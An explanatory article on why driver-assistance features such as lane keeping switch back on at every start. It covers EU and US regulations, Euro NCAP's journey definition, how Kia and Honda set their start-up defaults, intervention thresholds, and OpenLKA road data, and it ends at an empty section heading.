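# Driver-assistance settings that switch back on at every start: lane keeping, mode confusion and remembered preferences

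## Which features reset, and what the driver notices

Driver-assistance features warn the driver, or briefly brake or steer, while the driver stays in charge. Most can be switched off, but in many new cars some of them come back on the next time the car starts.

In an ordinary case, a driver gets tired of the steering wheel tugging on Monday and switches lane keeping off. On Tuesday, ten minutes after starting the same car, the driver moves towards the centre line of a narrow road to leave room for a parked van, and the wheel pushes back towards the van. The car has no fault. Lane keeping is on again because Monday's choice lasted only until the end of that start cycle (the period from one switching-on of the car's electronics to the next).

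### Four functions that watch the lane

Lane departure warning makes a sound, shows a light or shakes the wheel when the car is about to leave its lane, but it does not steer. Lane keeping assist briefly turns the wheel a little when the car is about to cross a lane marking. It does not steer while the car stays in the middle of its lane. Some cars offer the two as options in one menu. Hyundai's *Lane Keeping Assist settings* lists "Assist", "Warning Only" and "Off", and under "Warning Only" the driver has to do all the steering.

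Emergency lane keeping corrects the car's path only when it leaves its lane dangerously, such as over a road edge or a solid line, or towards oncoming or overtaking traffic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), which sets the EU's technical rules for the system, specifies a warning and a correction of limited duration, made by steering or by braking individual wheels. At a dashed line the regulation requires only the warning, because drivers may lawfully cross it and, according to the Commission, current technology struggles to judge whether they mean to.

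Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. The driver switches it on, typically for a long stretch of motorway. Honda's *Lane Keeping Assist System (LKAS)* describes it as "for your convenience only". The system stops working if the driver lets go of the wheel.

Brand names are a poor guide to what a feature does. Kia's Lane Keeping Assist is lane keeping assist, but Honda's Lane Keeping Assist System is lane centring. Honda's nearest equivalent to Kia's feature is called Road Departure Mitigation. It also has some emergency functions, since it reacts to the pavement edge and oncoming vehicles as well as to lane markings.

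The same question about starting settings applies to intelligent speed assistance and driver monitoring. Intelligent speed assistance detects the speed limit from a camera, map data or both, and warns or resists when the driver exceeds it. Driver monitoring usually uses a cabin camera to detect whether the driver is attentive, distracted or drowsy.

Lane keeping assist went from rare to near-standard equipment in the United States in under ten years. In the data for PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), 1.4% of model year 2015 vehicles had it, compared with 86.3% of model year 2023 vehicles. PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers share equipment records with the US road-safety agency, and the non-profit MITRE publishes its results. Over the same years, lane departure warning rose from 12.6% to 92.5%, and lane centring from 0.8% to 53.9%. The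 yearly counts add up to roughly 42 million vehicles with lane keeping assist, out of 98 million. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, cite the 1.4% and 86.3% figures when they call lane keeping assist standard on most new US passenger vehicles.

These numbers cover nine manufacturers with about 80% of the US market and exclude Kia's models. The last model year includes only vehicles built by the end of July 2023. The manufacturers decided which of their vehicles met the definition, without any performance test. A vehicle with the feature is counted even if its owner always turns it off.

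### Three ways to start

For every feature with an off switch, the carmaker has to choose whether it is on or off when the car starts. Three policies are common, and one car can have all three. The Honda Accord does, according to Honda's *2026 Accord Owner's Manual* and lane-centring instructions.

| Policy | At each start | Example from the Honda Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Reset-to-on | The feature is on, whatever the driver chose before | Automatic emergency braking (Collision Mitigation Braking System) |
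| Reset-to-off | The feature is off until the driver switches it on | Lane centring (Lane Keeping Assist System) |
| Remembered setting | The feature is in the state in which the driver last left it | Lane keeping (Road Departure Mitigation) |

Emergency functions usually start on and comfort functions usually start off, even when both control the steering, as emergency lane keeping and lane centring do. A correction at the road's edge is most useful when the driver has stopped paying attention, and a driver who has fallen asleep cannot switch the function on, so it has to be on already. This should in principle be little trouble for an attentive driver, because emergency lane keeping does nothing as long as the car stays in its lane.

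Lane centring steers continuously, but only under certain conditions. Honda's version needs detectable markings on both sides, a straight or gently curving road and a speed between about 45 and 90 mph. The driver has to know that it is running, because they must keep steering along with it and take over when the markings can no longer be detected. If it were on from the moment the car started, it would begin steering whenever those conditions were met, perhaps some way into the trip, without the driver having asked. A driver who has to press a button has asked for the help and knows roughly when it began. The engineering classification that PARTS uses also separates the two systems. Lane keeping assist counts as level 0, "no driving automation", because its steering is momentary, and lane centring counts as level 1 because its steering is sustained.

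The logic is reasonable but does not make a reset necessary. In the Honda Accord, automatic braking comes back on at every start and the driver cannot switch it off while driving, but lane keeping, which is also there for safety, stays off until the driver switches it on again. The claim that an attentive driver loses little also depends on the car correctly detecting what the driver intends. On Tuesday's narrow road it failed to do so, and the result was an unwanted intervention, which is a warning or steering correction given when the driver is in control and means to drive that way.

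Ordinary lane keeping assist steers only for a moment, like the emergency function, but it can do so at markings that drivers cross on purpose many times a day.

### One button on a Kia

Kia's manuals describe different startup behavior in different markets for otherwise the same feature. *Turning Lane Keeping Assist On/Off*, a page from the 2026 Tasman pickup manual, gives one set of instructions for Europe and Australia and another for everywhere else.

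In Europe and Australia, lane keeping comes on whenever the driver switches on the vehicle. To switch it off, the driver presses and holds a button on the steering wheel. EU law requires the reset, and it requires at least two deliberate actions to switch off the full emergency function. The law gives press-and-hold as an example, which probably explains why a quick tap is not enough.

A quick tap instead turns Lane Following Assist, Kia's lane centring, on or off. So a driver who wants the car to stop steering but lets go of the button too early can end up with more steering help than before, because lane keeping is still on and lane centring is now on or waiting for a suitable road.

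Outside Europe and Australia, the long press works in the same way, but according to a note on the page, the function "will maintain its last setting even if the vehicle is restarted". The manuals do not consistently limit the reset to markets with European-style rules, however. Kia's *Lane Safety*, another page of the same Tasman manual, lists more markets where the setting does not carry over: Europe, Australia, Russia, Brazil, Mexico and a group that Kia labels only "General". The two pages therefore contradict each other about whether a car in Brazil remembers the setting.

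American cars are also split. The 2024 EV6 remembers the lane-keeping setting, according to the American edition of Kia's *Turning Lane Keeping Assist On/Off*. For another 2024 American model, Kia tells owners that lane keeping will always turn on with the vehicle. Kia's *Lane Keeping Assist settings*, from a 2026 American manual, also describes the function turning back on after a restart. EU law does not govern cars sold in the United States, so it cannot be the direct cause of the reset in those two cases. Kia gives no reason. My guess is that maintaining one version of the software for several markets is simpler.

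The car can store preferences through a restart, so a lack of memory doesn't explain the reset. According to the 2026 American manual, the car keeps the last settings for warning volume and for the choice between sound and vibration. The warning itself still comes back on if the owner had turned it off.

Lane keeping can also come on partway through a trip. On the Tasman it turns on together with Highway Driving Assist, Kia's combined driving aid for motorways, and the driver cannot then switch it off. In Europe and Australia it may also come on if the cabin camera detects a drowsy driver, but a long press still switches it off in that case. When the driver switches the comfort functions off after using Highway Driving Assist, lane keeping stays on in the countries on the longer list. Elsewhere it returns to its earlier setting.

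### What reaches the driver

The driver's first sign on Tuesday morning that lane keeping is back on is the colour of an icon. In the Tasman the icon is yellow when lane keeping is off, grey when it is on but the conditions for it to operate are not met, and green when they are. It was therefore yellow when Monday's drive ended and grey when Tuesday's began. A driver who does not know the colour code will learn little from this change, and the code varies within the brand. In the 2024 American model that always resets, the icon goes out when lane keeping is off. A driver who misses the change may make what researchers call a mode error, which means acting in a way that would suit a different state of the machine from the one it is in.

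The display can also mislead by showing that the car detects the lane when it may be detecting it poorly. Yang and colleagues studied about 11 hours of ordinary driving in 13 production models from three manufacturers. They compared the lane status on the dashboard with the confidence of a separate camera system pointed at the same road, and with the driver's own steering. They had no definitive record of when the markings were readable, so they estimated this statistically from the pattern of agreement among the three signals. By that estimate, the dashboards reported the lane as "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. The estimate assumes that errors in the three signals are independent. Much of the problem is visible without the statistical model, though. In half of the episodes in which the separate camera had low confidence, the dashboard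 never reported a lost lane.

Most drivers, then, probably find out that a feature is back on when they feel it act through the steering wheel. In the Accord, Road Departure Mitigation shows a visual alert, vibrates the wheel rapidly and steers. It acts only between about 45 and 90 mph, with the turn signals off, and only if the system detects that the driver is not actively accelerating, braking or steering. The driver can cancel it by turning the wheel. Honda warns that owners may sometimes not notice it working, because of the road surface or their own driving. A driver who didn't notice it on one trip can therefore be startled by it on a later one.

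People report the lane-keeping interventions that startle them. In *Is technology ruining new cars?*, a 2025 article for the British consumer organisation Which?, Passingham describes a 75-year-old driver whose Hyundai i20 corrected the steering as she crossed centre lines to get round parked cars in town. She found it "terrifying" to feel the wheel spin and the car begin to swerve. Passingham, who had moved from a 2018 car to a series of new ones, felt cars jitter on country lanes. According to the article, lane keeping tends to work poorly on narrow roads and often fails to account for cyclists and parked cars. In these conditions, a careful driver has good reason to move towards or over a line, often without signalling.

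In a representative survey of 1,584 UK car owners that Which? ran in January 2025, 42% said that at least some of the time they turned off lane keeping, 46% speed assistance, and 32% attention and drowsiness monitoring. "At least some of the time" covers both a driver who holds the button down at every start and one who does so twice a year on a road with bad markings. The reset is a daily chore for the first driver, but it saves the second from having to remember to switch the function back on.

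Passingham notes that in many cars the driver cannot switch off ordinary lane keeping without also losing the emergency function. A driver who objects only to being nudged at the centre line of a village street therefore has to give up the correction at the edge of a fast road as well, and both functions switch back on at the next start.

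## The laws and safety ratings that require the reset

Regulators wrote resets into law well before lane keeping assist was common. In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, wrote a reset into its rule for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels, and can cut engine power, when a car starts to skid.

### Stability control in the United States

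NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 126 requires electronic stability control (ESC) in every new light vehicle. The agency published the rule in the Federal Register (2007) and phased it in between September 2008 and September 2011. The manufacturer may add a button that switches the system off, but the system must return to its fully working default mode at each new ignition cycle, whatever the driver chose before. An "ESC Off" light must stay on as long as the system is off.

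NHTSA allowed the button because stability control sometimes gets in the way. The system works out the car's speed from its wheels, so when they spin in deep snow, it can register a high speed and intervene, which makes it harder to drive out. The agency also cited snow chains and racetracks. It worried, too, that without a button some drivers would find their own way to disable the system permanently. A button that turned the system off only until the next start seemed like the best answer to both problems.

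Several safety groups thought this too generous. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety pointed out that a driver could cover long distances unprotected before the next restart. If there had to be a button, the group wanted it to need a long press or several actions in a row. Consumers Union wanted the system to switch itself back on at 25 mph, because a driver who has got out of a snowdrift may forget to restart the car. Public Citizen suggested a timed reminder. NHTSA replied that manufacturers were free to bring the system back sooner and that it expected many to do so. It refused to require this because a driver on a racetrack would keep losing the setting and might then disable the system permanently.

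Resetting stability control at the next start was therefore a compromise. The reset comes soon enough to limit the harm if a driver forgets to turn the system back on, and late enough that few drivers have a reason to cut wires to keep it off. Leaving it off could do considerable harm. In amendments published in the Federal Register (2008), NHTSA cited its own crash study, which found that stability control reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 36% for passenger cars and 63% for SUVs.

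This reasoning suits stability control because drivers usually switch it off for a particular place, such as a snowdrift or a racetrack, which they have probably left by the next time they start the car. But a driver who dislikes being nudged at the centre line of a village street will dislike it just as much tomorrow. NHTSA feared that drivers might permanently disable a system that had no off button, and the irritation of having to switch a system off every day could lead them to do the same.

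The reset has exceptions even for stability control. The 2007 rule let the system stay off after a restart if the driver had selected a low-speed off-road setting with a mechanical control, because the car cannot move a lever back. Manufacturers petitioned for broader exceptions, and in 2008 NHTSA extended the exception to low-range four-wheel drive, however the driver selects it. The agency accepted that a driver could be in danger if the car stalled on a steep hill and restarted in a different setting.

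NHTSA also allows a car to restart in high-range four-wheel drive with the front and rear axles locked together, as long as its stability control still passes the stability part of the official test. Drivers use this configuration on snow and dirt roads. FMVSS 126 therefore allows a driver's choice to remain in effect after a restart where undoing it would create a hazard.

Manufacturers can also design a car to cancel the driver's choice early. Honda told NHTSA that its cars overrode the off button in some situations, such as when a tyre had low pressure. NHTSA replied in the Federal Register in 2007 that it had never meant to prohibit this.

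### The European Union's General Safety Regulation

About 25,300 people died on EU roads in 2017, and the figure had not improved for four years. The EU responded with *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation, which made a set of driver-assistance systems compulsory. The regulation began to apply on 6 July 2022. According to the Irish Road Safety Authority's *General Safety Regulation (GSR2)*, several of its new features became mandatory for newly manufactured vehicles on 7 July 2024.

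The reset happens when the "vehicle master control switch" is activated. This is the regulation's term for the device that switches on the car's electronics. An engine that stops at a red light and starts again does not trigger the reset, because the electronics stay on.

Article 7 of the regulation covers automatic emergency braking and emergency lane keeping in cars and vans. Both must be in normal operation each time the driver activates the switch. The driver can switch them off only one at a time and only by a sequence of actions, which limits what a one-touch preset button can do. The driver must be able to silence the warning sounds easily without turning off the rest of the system, and must be able to override the braking or steering at any moment.

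Article 6 is looser about intelligent speed assistance, which it requires in lorries and buses as well as cars. The system must be on at each start and the driver must be able to switch it off, but the article does not require a sequence of actions, so one press could be enough under this article. The car may continue to show the speed limit after the driver switches the system off.

Article 6 has no separate provision for silencing the sound of speed assistance, but manufacturers do not have to use sound. The article allows feedback through the accelerator, and the detailed rules in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958 also allow vibration or automatic control of the car's speed.

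Article 6 also requires drowsiness and distraction warnings, but it has no rule on whether they must be on at the start of a trip or whether the driver can switch them off. It does require the systems to delete their data immediately after processing it, and it prohibits two separate warnings at once for the same driver action. The article leaves the technical requirements to the Commission, which set them in Delegated Regulations 2021/1341 (drowsiness) and 2023/2590 (distraction). Any legal requirement for these warnings to switch back on at every start would have to come from those acts, because the General Safety Regulation itself does not impose one.

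The three kinds of rule look like this side by side.

| System | State at each start | Switching it off | Silencing the sound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking and emergency lane keeping | On | One system at a time, by a sequence of actions | Must be easy |
| Intelligent speed assistance | On | Must be possible; no sequence specified | No separate rule in the regulation |
| Drowsiness and distraction warning | No rule in the regulation | No rule in the regulation | No rule in the regulation |

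### The official reasons

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* says drivers should be able to switch off speed assistance because bad weather, conflicting road markings at roadworks, or misleading, defective or missing signs can cause false warnings. Drivers should be able to keep the system off "for as long as necessary", but it should always be active when the ignition is switched on.

For emergency braking and lane keeping, they mentioned shortcomings in the road. The system should then deactivate itself or, failing that, the driver should be able to switch it off. The deactivation "should only last for the period when the system is not fully operational". Read strictly, that period could be much shorter than a start cycle. A driver who switches lane keeping off for two kilometres of roadworks would have to switch it back on at the end of them. If the driver forgets, the reset switches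 it on at the next start.

Both passages treat the off switch as a remedy for a system that cannot read the road properly. Neither covers drivers who do not want the system even when it works as designed. The reasoning also depends on the fault being temporary, but a fault can be permanent. Someone whose daily route passes a sign that the camera always misreads has a good reason to drive with speed assistance off, and the reset means they have to switch it off every morning.

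The legislators noted in the same preamble that these systems can save more lives if they are convenient to use, and they asked manufacturers to do their utmost to design them that way. When the European Commission wrote the detailed rules for emergency lane keeping in 2021, it reasoned that unnecessary interventions may prompt drivers to switch the system off, with a loss of potential safety benefit. For this reason, among others, it did not require the system to steer at dashed lines, but it kept the reset.

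### Whether ordinary lane keeping assist is covered

Under the Commission's 2021 rules, a car must demonstrate the reset to gain approval, so a car that remembered the driver's choice would fail. The tester switches the car on and deactivates the system, and a warning signal must light up. The tester then switches the car off and on again and checks that the signal has not come back, which shows that the system is working again.

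The Commission accepts Kia's press-and-hold as a way to switch off the full function, and it also accepts selecting a menu option and confirming it. The 2021 rules do not require a manufacturer to provide a way to switch the system off, but if it provides one, the reset and the two-action rule apply. However, drivers must always be able to switch off intelligent speed assistance.

The driver can mute the lane warning without losing the warning itself or the steering correction. Neither regulation is explicit about whether the sound must return at the next start. The duty to reinstate the "full" function suggests that it must, but a manufacturer could argue that a car with the sound muted still has the full function.

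A car may automatically turn off emergency lane keeping when it has a trailer attached, when it is off-road or being towed, or when stability control is off. The function must turn back on as soon as the condition ends, even if the car has not been restarted.

Neither regulation has a separate rule for lane keeping assist. The General Safety Regulation defines an emergency lane-keeping system as one that helps the driver keep a safe position "at least" when the car is leaving its lane, or is about to, and a collision might be imminent. The words "at least" allow a system to do more than this but do not require it to.

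The Commission's minimum technical requirements are that the warning work between 65 and 130 km/h, and that the steering correction work between 70 and 130 km/h, at solid lines only. A car can therefore comply without ever correcting the steering at a dashed centre line or in a street with a 50 km/h limit. EU law probably did not require the corrections felt by the driver whose Hyundai adjusted her steering in town as she went round parked cars.

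Whether that extra steering has to return at every start depends on how the manufacturer builds and labels it. If emergency lane keeping is a separate function with its own switch, that function resets and the car can remember the driver's setting for ordinary lane keeping assist. Many cars instead have a single switch for both, so the ordinary nudges return along with the emergency function.

EU law allows manufacturers to put the emergency function and the nudge at a dashed line behind one button or separate ones. The law requires the emergency function to reset, but the nudge resets largely because the manufacturer put both behind one button. A driver who complains that "the EU" turns the nudging back on is therefore only partly right. Manufacturers have practical design reasons for using one button, since one camera and one steering motor can serve both functions and a driver may find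 two similar switches confusing.

### Euro NCAP's journeys and the driver's door

Euro NCAP is a European programme that tests new cars and publishes star ratings. Its rules have no legal force, but manufacturers design cars to meet them because a poor rating can hurt sales. It uses the term "default-ON" for functions that must be on at the start of every journey, and it changed the term's definition between two versions of the same document.

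The November 2024 version of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2024) required a default-ON function to return to normal operation each time the vehicle master control switch was activated, as EU law does. It did not allow the driver to switch the function off "with a single push of a button". The document did not define a journey.

The July 2026 version, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), made three changes:

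- A journey now has a definition. It starts when the driver activates the master control switch, and it lasts until the switch is off and the driver's door has been opened.
- The sentence about returning at each activation of the switch is gone. A default-ON function only has to be on at the start of each journey.
- The ban on switching off with a single push became a ban on a single *momentary* push. This makes it clear that holding a button down is acceptable, as it already was under EU law.

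The first two changes matter together. Under the new wording, switching the car off and on again does not end a journey if the driver's door stays shut. The difference shows at short stops, for a driver who has already switched a function off:

| What happens at the stop | Emergency lane keeping under EU law | A default-ON function under Euro NCAP's July 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| The driver leaves the car on and gets out to open a gate | May stay off | May stay off |
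| The driver switches the car off at a level crossing, stays seated and restarts | Must be on again | May stay off |
| The driver switches off outside a school, a child gets into the back, and the driver restarts | Must be on again | May stay off |
| The driver switches off, gets out to pay for fuel and restarts | Must be on again | Must be on again |

If a car switches off its electronics when the driver gets out, stopping to open a gate would also count as the end of a journey.

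Euro NCAP does not say why its definition includes the door, but an obvious reason is that an open driver's door is an easily detected sign that someone else may be about to drive. If the door has stayed shut, the person who made the choice is almost certainly still in the seat, so keeping the choice does not impose it on anyone else. The sign is crude, however. Neither Euro NCAP's definition nor the EU's sets a minimum time, so a nurse who visits eight patients in a morning and switches the car off at each house starts a new journey after every visit.

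The new definition cannot loosen EU legal requirements, so in a car sold in the EU, emergency lane keeping still has to switch back on at the level crossing. The definition does affect cars sold elsewhere and functions that the law does not require to reset. One such function is local hazard information, such as notice of a broken-down vehicle ahead, for which Euro NCAP gives points.

Euro NCAP also requires only some functions to be on at every start. It defines emergency lane keeping as a "default ON" correction, so a version that stayed off across journeys would not meet the definition. Its definitions of lane keeping assist and lane departure warning do not include this condition.

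Euro NCAP treats speed similarly. The speed-limit display has to be on at the start of the journey, with a visual warning, such as a flashing sign, when the driver exceeds the limit. Systems that actively hold the car to the limit earn up to 8 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance and do not have to be default-ON. Euro NCAP also gives separate points for driver acceptance, and it states that drivers may configure speed functions that go beyond the legal minimum. The rating therefore does not require manufacturers to reset more speed functions than the law does.

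### Other countries in late 2026

The European rule for emergency lane keeping is spreading through the United Nations, where a 1958 agreement lets countries draw up common vehicle regulations and recognise each other's approvals. According to *UN Regulation No. 178* (2025), a page from the regulation-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, Australia proposed a UN regulation in 2024 based on the Commission's 2021 text. All 37 parties present voted in favour, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Emergency Lane Keeping Systems (ELKS)* (2025) records, and the regulation, which covers cars and vans, entered into force on 11 January 2026.

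A UN regulation of this kind sets out how a system must work to gain approval. Each government decides whether to make the system compulsory in its own market. But the regulation makes the European reset the easiest one for other governments to adopt, because manufacturers already build cars that comply.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Australia presented a first set of amendments in January 2026 that would extend the rule to roads without lane markings, with transitional dates between May 2027 and May 2029. The Commission's 2021 rules do not require the system to work on those roads, because it relies on detecting the markings.

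Australia plans to make emergency lane keeping compulsory. The consultation draft of the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 107/00* would apply the requirement to new models from 1 November 2027 and to all vehicles from 1 November 2028. Lane keeping already switches back on at every start in the Australian version of Kia's 2026 Tasman, but a national requirement that has not yet taken effect cannot be the cause. Kia may be using its European software or responding to Australia's own crash-rating programme.

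New EU rules stopped applying in Great Britain at the end of 2020, before the General Safety Regulation took effect, and Britain did not adopt the same requirements at the time. In January 2026 the British government proposed requiring a similar set of safety technologies. Many British drivers already have the reset, probably because their cars share software with EU models.

The United States has no counterpart to the European reset for lane keeping, but its rule for automatic emergency braking is stricter than a reset. NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in 2024, with compliance due from September 2029. As issued, the standard bars manufacturers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to switch automatic emergency braking off, except in law-enforcement vehicles. A control with another main purpose, such as a towing mode, may switch automatic emergency braking off as a side effect.

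This is very different from NHTSA's position in 2007, when it argued that drivers without an off button might disable stability control permanently. Differences between the two systems could justify the change. A driver stuck in snow needs to switch stability control off, but it is harder to think of an ordinary trip on which a driver needs emergency braking off. Lane keeping assist fits neither approach well, because many drivers have an everyday reason to want it off.

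### Law, rating points and the manufacturer's choice

The table separates the three sources of the reset for the main features. "EU" and "US" mark where a legal requirement applies.

| Feature | Law | Only earns rating points | Manufacturer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | US: returns to its default mode at each ignition cycle, except in some four-wheel-drive settings | – | Whether to fit an off button; whether the system returns sooner |
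| Automatic emergency braking | EU: on at each start, off only by a sequence of actions. US: no dedicated off control once FMVSS 127 applies | – | EU: the exact sequence of actions |
| Emergency lane keeping | EU: on at each start; at least two deliberate actions to switch off the full function | Starting on, where no law requires it | Whether it has its own switch |
| Ordinary lane keeping assist | No start rule of its own | No default-ON condition in Euro NCAP's definition | Reset or remembered, unless it shares a switch with the emergency function |
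| Intelligent speed assistance | EU: on at each start, with a way to switch it off | Speed-limit display and visual warning on at the start of each journey | Whether stronger speed control starts on or off |
| Drowsiness and distraction warning | EU: compulsory equipment, with the technical requirements in separate acts | – | Whatever those acts leave open |
| Lane centring | No start rule in the General Safety Regulation | Points for steering assistance, with no default-ON condition in the definition | On, off or remembered |

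## How lane keeping decides to steer, and why it sometimes steers against the driver

Lane keeping can measure only where the car is going, so it has to infer whether the driver means to go there. It sometimes gets this wrong, as it did beside the parked van on Tuesday. Few drivers would object to finding it on again if it only ever corrected their mistakes.

Manufacturers rarely publish their exact settings, which Park, Han and Lee (2018), in *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective*, presume to be trade secrets. The general sequence is well known, though:

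1. A camera behind the windscreen finds the lane markings.
2. Software estimates how far the car is from the line and how fast it is moving sideways towards it.
3. The distance, or the time left before the car reaches the line, falls below a threshold.
4. The software checks for signs that the driver means to cross, such as an indicator or firm steering, and for conditions that rule out a correction, such as low speed.
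5. If it finds none, a motor turns the steering, or the brakes slow the wheels on one side to pull the car round.
6. The driver can override the correction by steering against it.

### Time to line crossing

The European Commission's 2021 rules for emergency lane keeping measure the distance from the outer edge of the tyre to the inner edge of the marking. The distance is zero when the tyre reaches that edge and negative once the tyre is past it.

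A car's sideways speed depends on its forward speed and its angle to the lane. A car travelling at 72 km/h and pointing less than one degree towards the line moves sideways at about 0.3 m/s. At 108 km/h, the same angle gives 0.45 m/s.

Dividing the distance by the sideways speed gives the time to line crossing:

*time to line crossing = distance to the line ÷ sideways speed*

For example, a car 1.85 m wide might drift sideways at 0.3 m/s, first in a narrow country lane and then in a main-road lane of ordinary width.

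| | 2.75 m lane | 3.5 m lane |
|---|---|---|
| Space on each side when the car is centred | 0.45 m | about 0.83 m |
| Time to line crossing from the centre | 1.5 s | 2.75 s |
| Space left after the car has moved 0.3 m | 0.15 m | about 0.53 m |
| Time to line crossing at that point | 0.5 s | 1.75 s |

Suppose lane keeping acts when the car is less than one second from crossing the lane line. In the narrow lane, the car reaches that threshold after moving only 15 cm, so a driver who moves over 30 cm to leave room for something will trigger it. The same manoeuvre won't trigger it in the wide lane. A trigger based on distance alone has the same problem, because the car starts closer to the line in the narrow lane.

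EU law mostly lets the manufacturer choose when the system starts to steer. The correction must stop the car from going more than 0.3 m over a solid line when it drifts sideways at 0.2 to 0.5 m/s (0.2 to 0.3 m/s above 100 km/h), so a manufacturer could wait until the tyre is on the line. If the threshold is adjustable, the official test uses the setting that intervenes latest. The test lane must be at least 3.5 m wide, so approval doesn't show how the system behaves in a 2.75 m lane.

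Some designs predict a position instead of counting down to the line. Park and colleagues built a simple version for their simulator:

*predicted offset = current offset from the lane centre + sideways speed × 1 second*

The steering torque (turning force, in newton metres, Nm) is zero until the predicted offset passes a chosen starting point. It then rises linearly to its set strength at a predicted offset of 2.45 m. With a strength of 2 Nm and a starting point of 0.4 m, a car 0.5 m off centre and drifting at 0.3 m/s has a predicted offset of 0.8 m. The torque is 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ (2.45 − 0.4), or about 0.4 Nm, which is a light tug. If the starting point is zero, the motor pulls whenever the car is off centre, and the system is close to lane centring.

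### Whether the driver means it

Checking the driver's intention is probably the hardest step to get right. The European Commission requires manufacturers to minimise warnings and corrections during manoeuvres the driver intends, but it does not say how. Each manufacturer must give the technical service that assesses the car a list of the signals its software uses, with limit values where possible.

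The technical service then checks these documents for one kind of error, where an unintended drift would suppress the correction. The prescribed track test of the correction also uses an unintended drift. The test driver steers gently towards a solid line at about 72 km/h and then stops applying any force to the wheel, for example by letting go, and the car has to correct its own path. None of the prescribed track tests checks whether the car intervenes when the driver passes a cyclist.

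A system tuned for this test has to treat a gentle movement towards the line, with no indicator, as a drift, but a careful driver passing a cyclist moves the same way. Moving over by half a metre in two seconds is an average sideways speed of 0.25 m/s, well inside the range in which the rules require a correction at a solid line. The software can more easily recognise a late, hard swerve as deliberate, so a driver who looks ahead and moves over smoothly may get more unwanted interventions than one who swerves late.

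### Perception errors and errors about the driver

Unwanted interventions happen mainly when the car misjudges where the lane is, or when it locates the lane correctly but the software wrongly treats the driver's path as a mistake.

| Situation | What goes wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| The driver passes a cyclist or parked car without indicating | Gentle steering looks like a drift (step 4) | About the driver |
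| The driver keeps a normal course in a narrow rural lane | Small movements reach the threshold (step 3) | About the driver |
| The driver takes a motorway exit without indicating | A deliberate exit looks like a departure (step 4) | About the driver |
| The driver stays on the motorway at an exit | The software follows the line that leads off to the exit (steps 1 and 2) | Perception |
| The driver follows new markings at roadworks | The camera picks up the old markings (step 1) | Perception |

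Better cameras should reduce perception errors, but they will not do much to stop the system from misjudging the driver, and could make it do so more often. Lane keeping that relies on markings does nothing on a village street where the paint has worn away. If the council repaints the lines, or the owner buys a car with a better camera, the system can start nudging the steering there.

Drivers often move away from the middle of the lane on purpose. In *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared human steering with that of production cars. They found that skilled drivers tend to move towards the inside of a bend. They also show examples of drivers edging away from oncoming vehicles while the automated steering stayed in the centre, but give no figure for how often drivers do this. Each of these habits brings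 the car closer to a line for a good reason, and on a narrow road that could trigger a correction.

The same researchers note that Tesla's Full Self-Driving already adjusts its path on bends and moves away from large vehicles and vulnerable road users. Software that gives cyclists more room could also recognise when a driver is doing the same, which a lane-keeping system that detects only lane markings has no basis for doing.

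### What the OpenLKA project recorded on the road

The best public evidence on how production cars follow a lane comes from *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025), a University of South Florida collection of 389.1 hours of driving data from 62 car models. Three drivers recorded 83% of this around Tampa in 19 rented models, starting in May 2024, and used the steering assistance whenever they reasonably could. Volunteers contributed the rest. A device on the windscreen recorded the car's internal messages and ran its own lane-detection software, without controlling the car.

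The project calls the feature lane keeping assist, but it mostly measured continuous steering, which is lane centring. We therefore cannot tell from the recordings how often an ordinary lane-keeping nudge annoys an attentive driver. They do show how well cars find the markings and hold a path, which both lane keeping and lane centring depend on. Current models may do better, since many of the recorded cars date from 2019 to 2022, according to *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance* (Wang and Zhou, 2025).

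On fairly straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the lane centre. Wang and colleagues counted a deviation of more than 0.25 m as an anomaly, and a deviation of more than 0.65 m, or any disengagement, as a critical failure. They sorted the failures into three groups.

Lane-keeping systems sometimes had trouble detecting the lane. On a pale road with white markings, one car moved 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left, almost out of its lane, while a large truck was passing on the left, and the driver had to take over. Faded paint, spray, snow and low sun also caused trouble. At ramps and merges, where lines disappear, some cars kept track of the lane and others mistook a different line for its edge.

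Yang and colleagues studied the difficult part of the same recordings, and their results give a rough idea of how much the markings matter. The separate camera system had low confidence in 8% of seconds on clear markings (about five minutes per hour), 13% on faded ones, 18% on low-contrast ones and 24% where something covered them. The differences were not statistically clear after they adjusted for speed, traffic and other conditions.

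At a merge, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected the markings clearly but still moved 0.4 m to the left as the right-hand line changed, and its lane keeping then disengaged. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed central where the road divided, although the markings there were harder to detect. The researchers speculate that Ford's software follows whichever line does not change. The cars were in different places, so this is not a fair comparison of the brands, but it suggests that good path-planning software can make up for poor detection.

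In a sharp left-hand bend, the Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide. The researchers think this happened because of safety limits on the steering motor's torque or on how fast it may turn the wheel. They calculate that how fast torque has to build up on the way into a bend grows with the cube of the car's speed, so a car going 20% faster needs it to build up about 73% faster.

The 1.2 m case was extreme. Wang and colleagues fitted a line to deviation against curvature, and by that fit a car runs only about 5 cm further out in a bend with a radius of about 170 m than on a straight road. They also found that the risk of deviation rose in tighter bends, and that reliability typically declined above about 98 km/h. These results don't give a failure rate per kilometre, because they selected failures and then added a similar amount of normal driving for comparison.

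Drivers would cope better with these failures if they could anticipate them. Wang and Zhou trained a small AI model to predict failures one to three seconds ahead from dashcam video and the car's own data. About 78% of its alerts were correct, but it caught only 47% of the failures. A newer model might well do better. Ordinary drivers, however, have to anticipate failures without seeing the car's internal data.

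### How hard the wheel pushes

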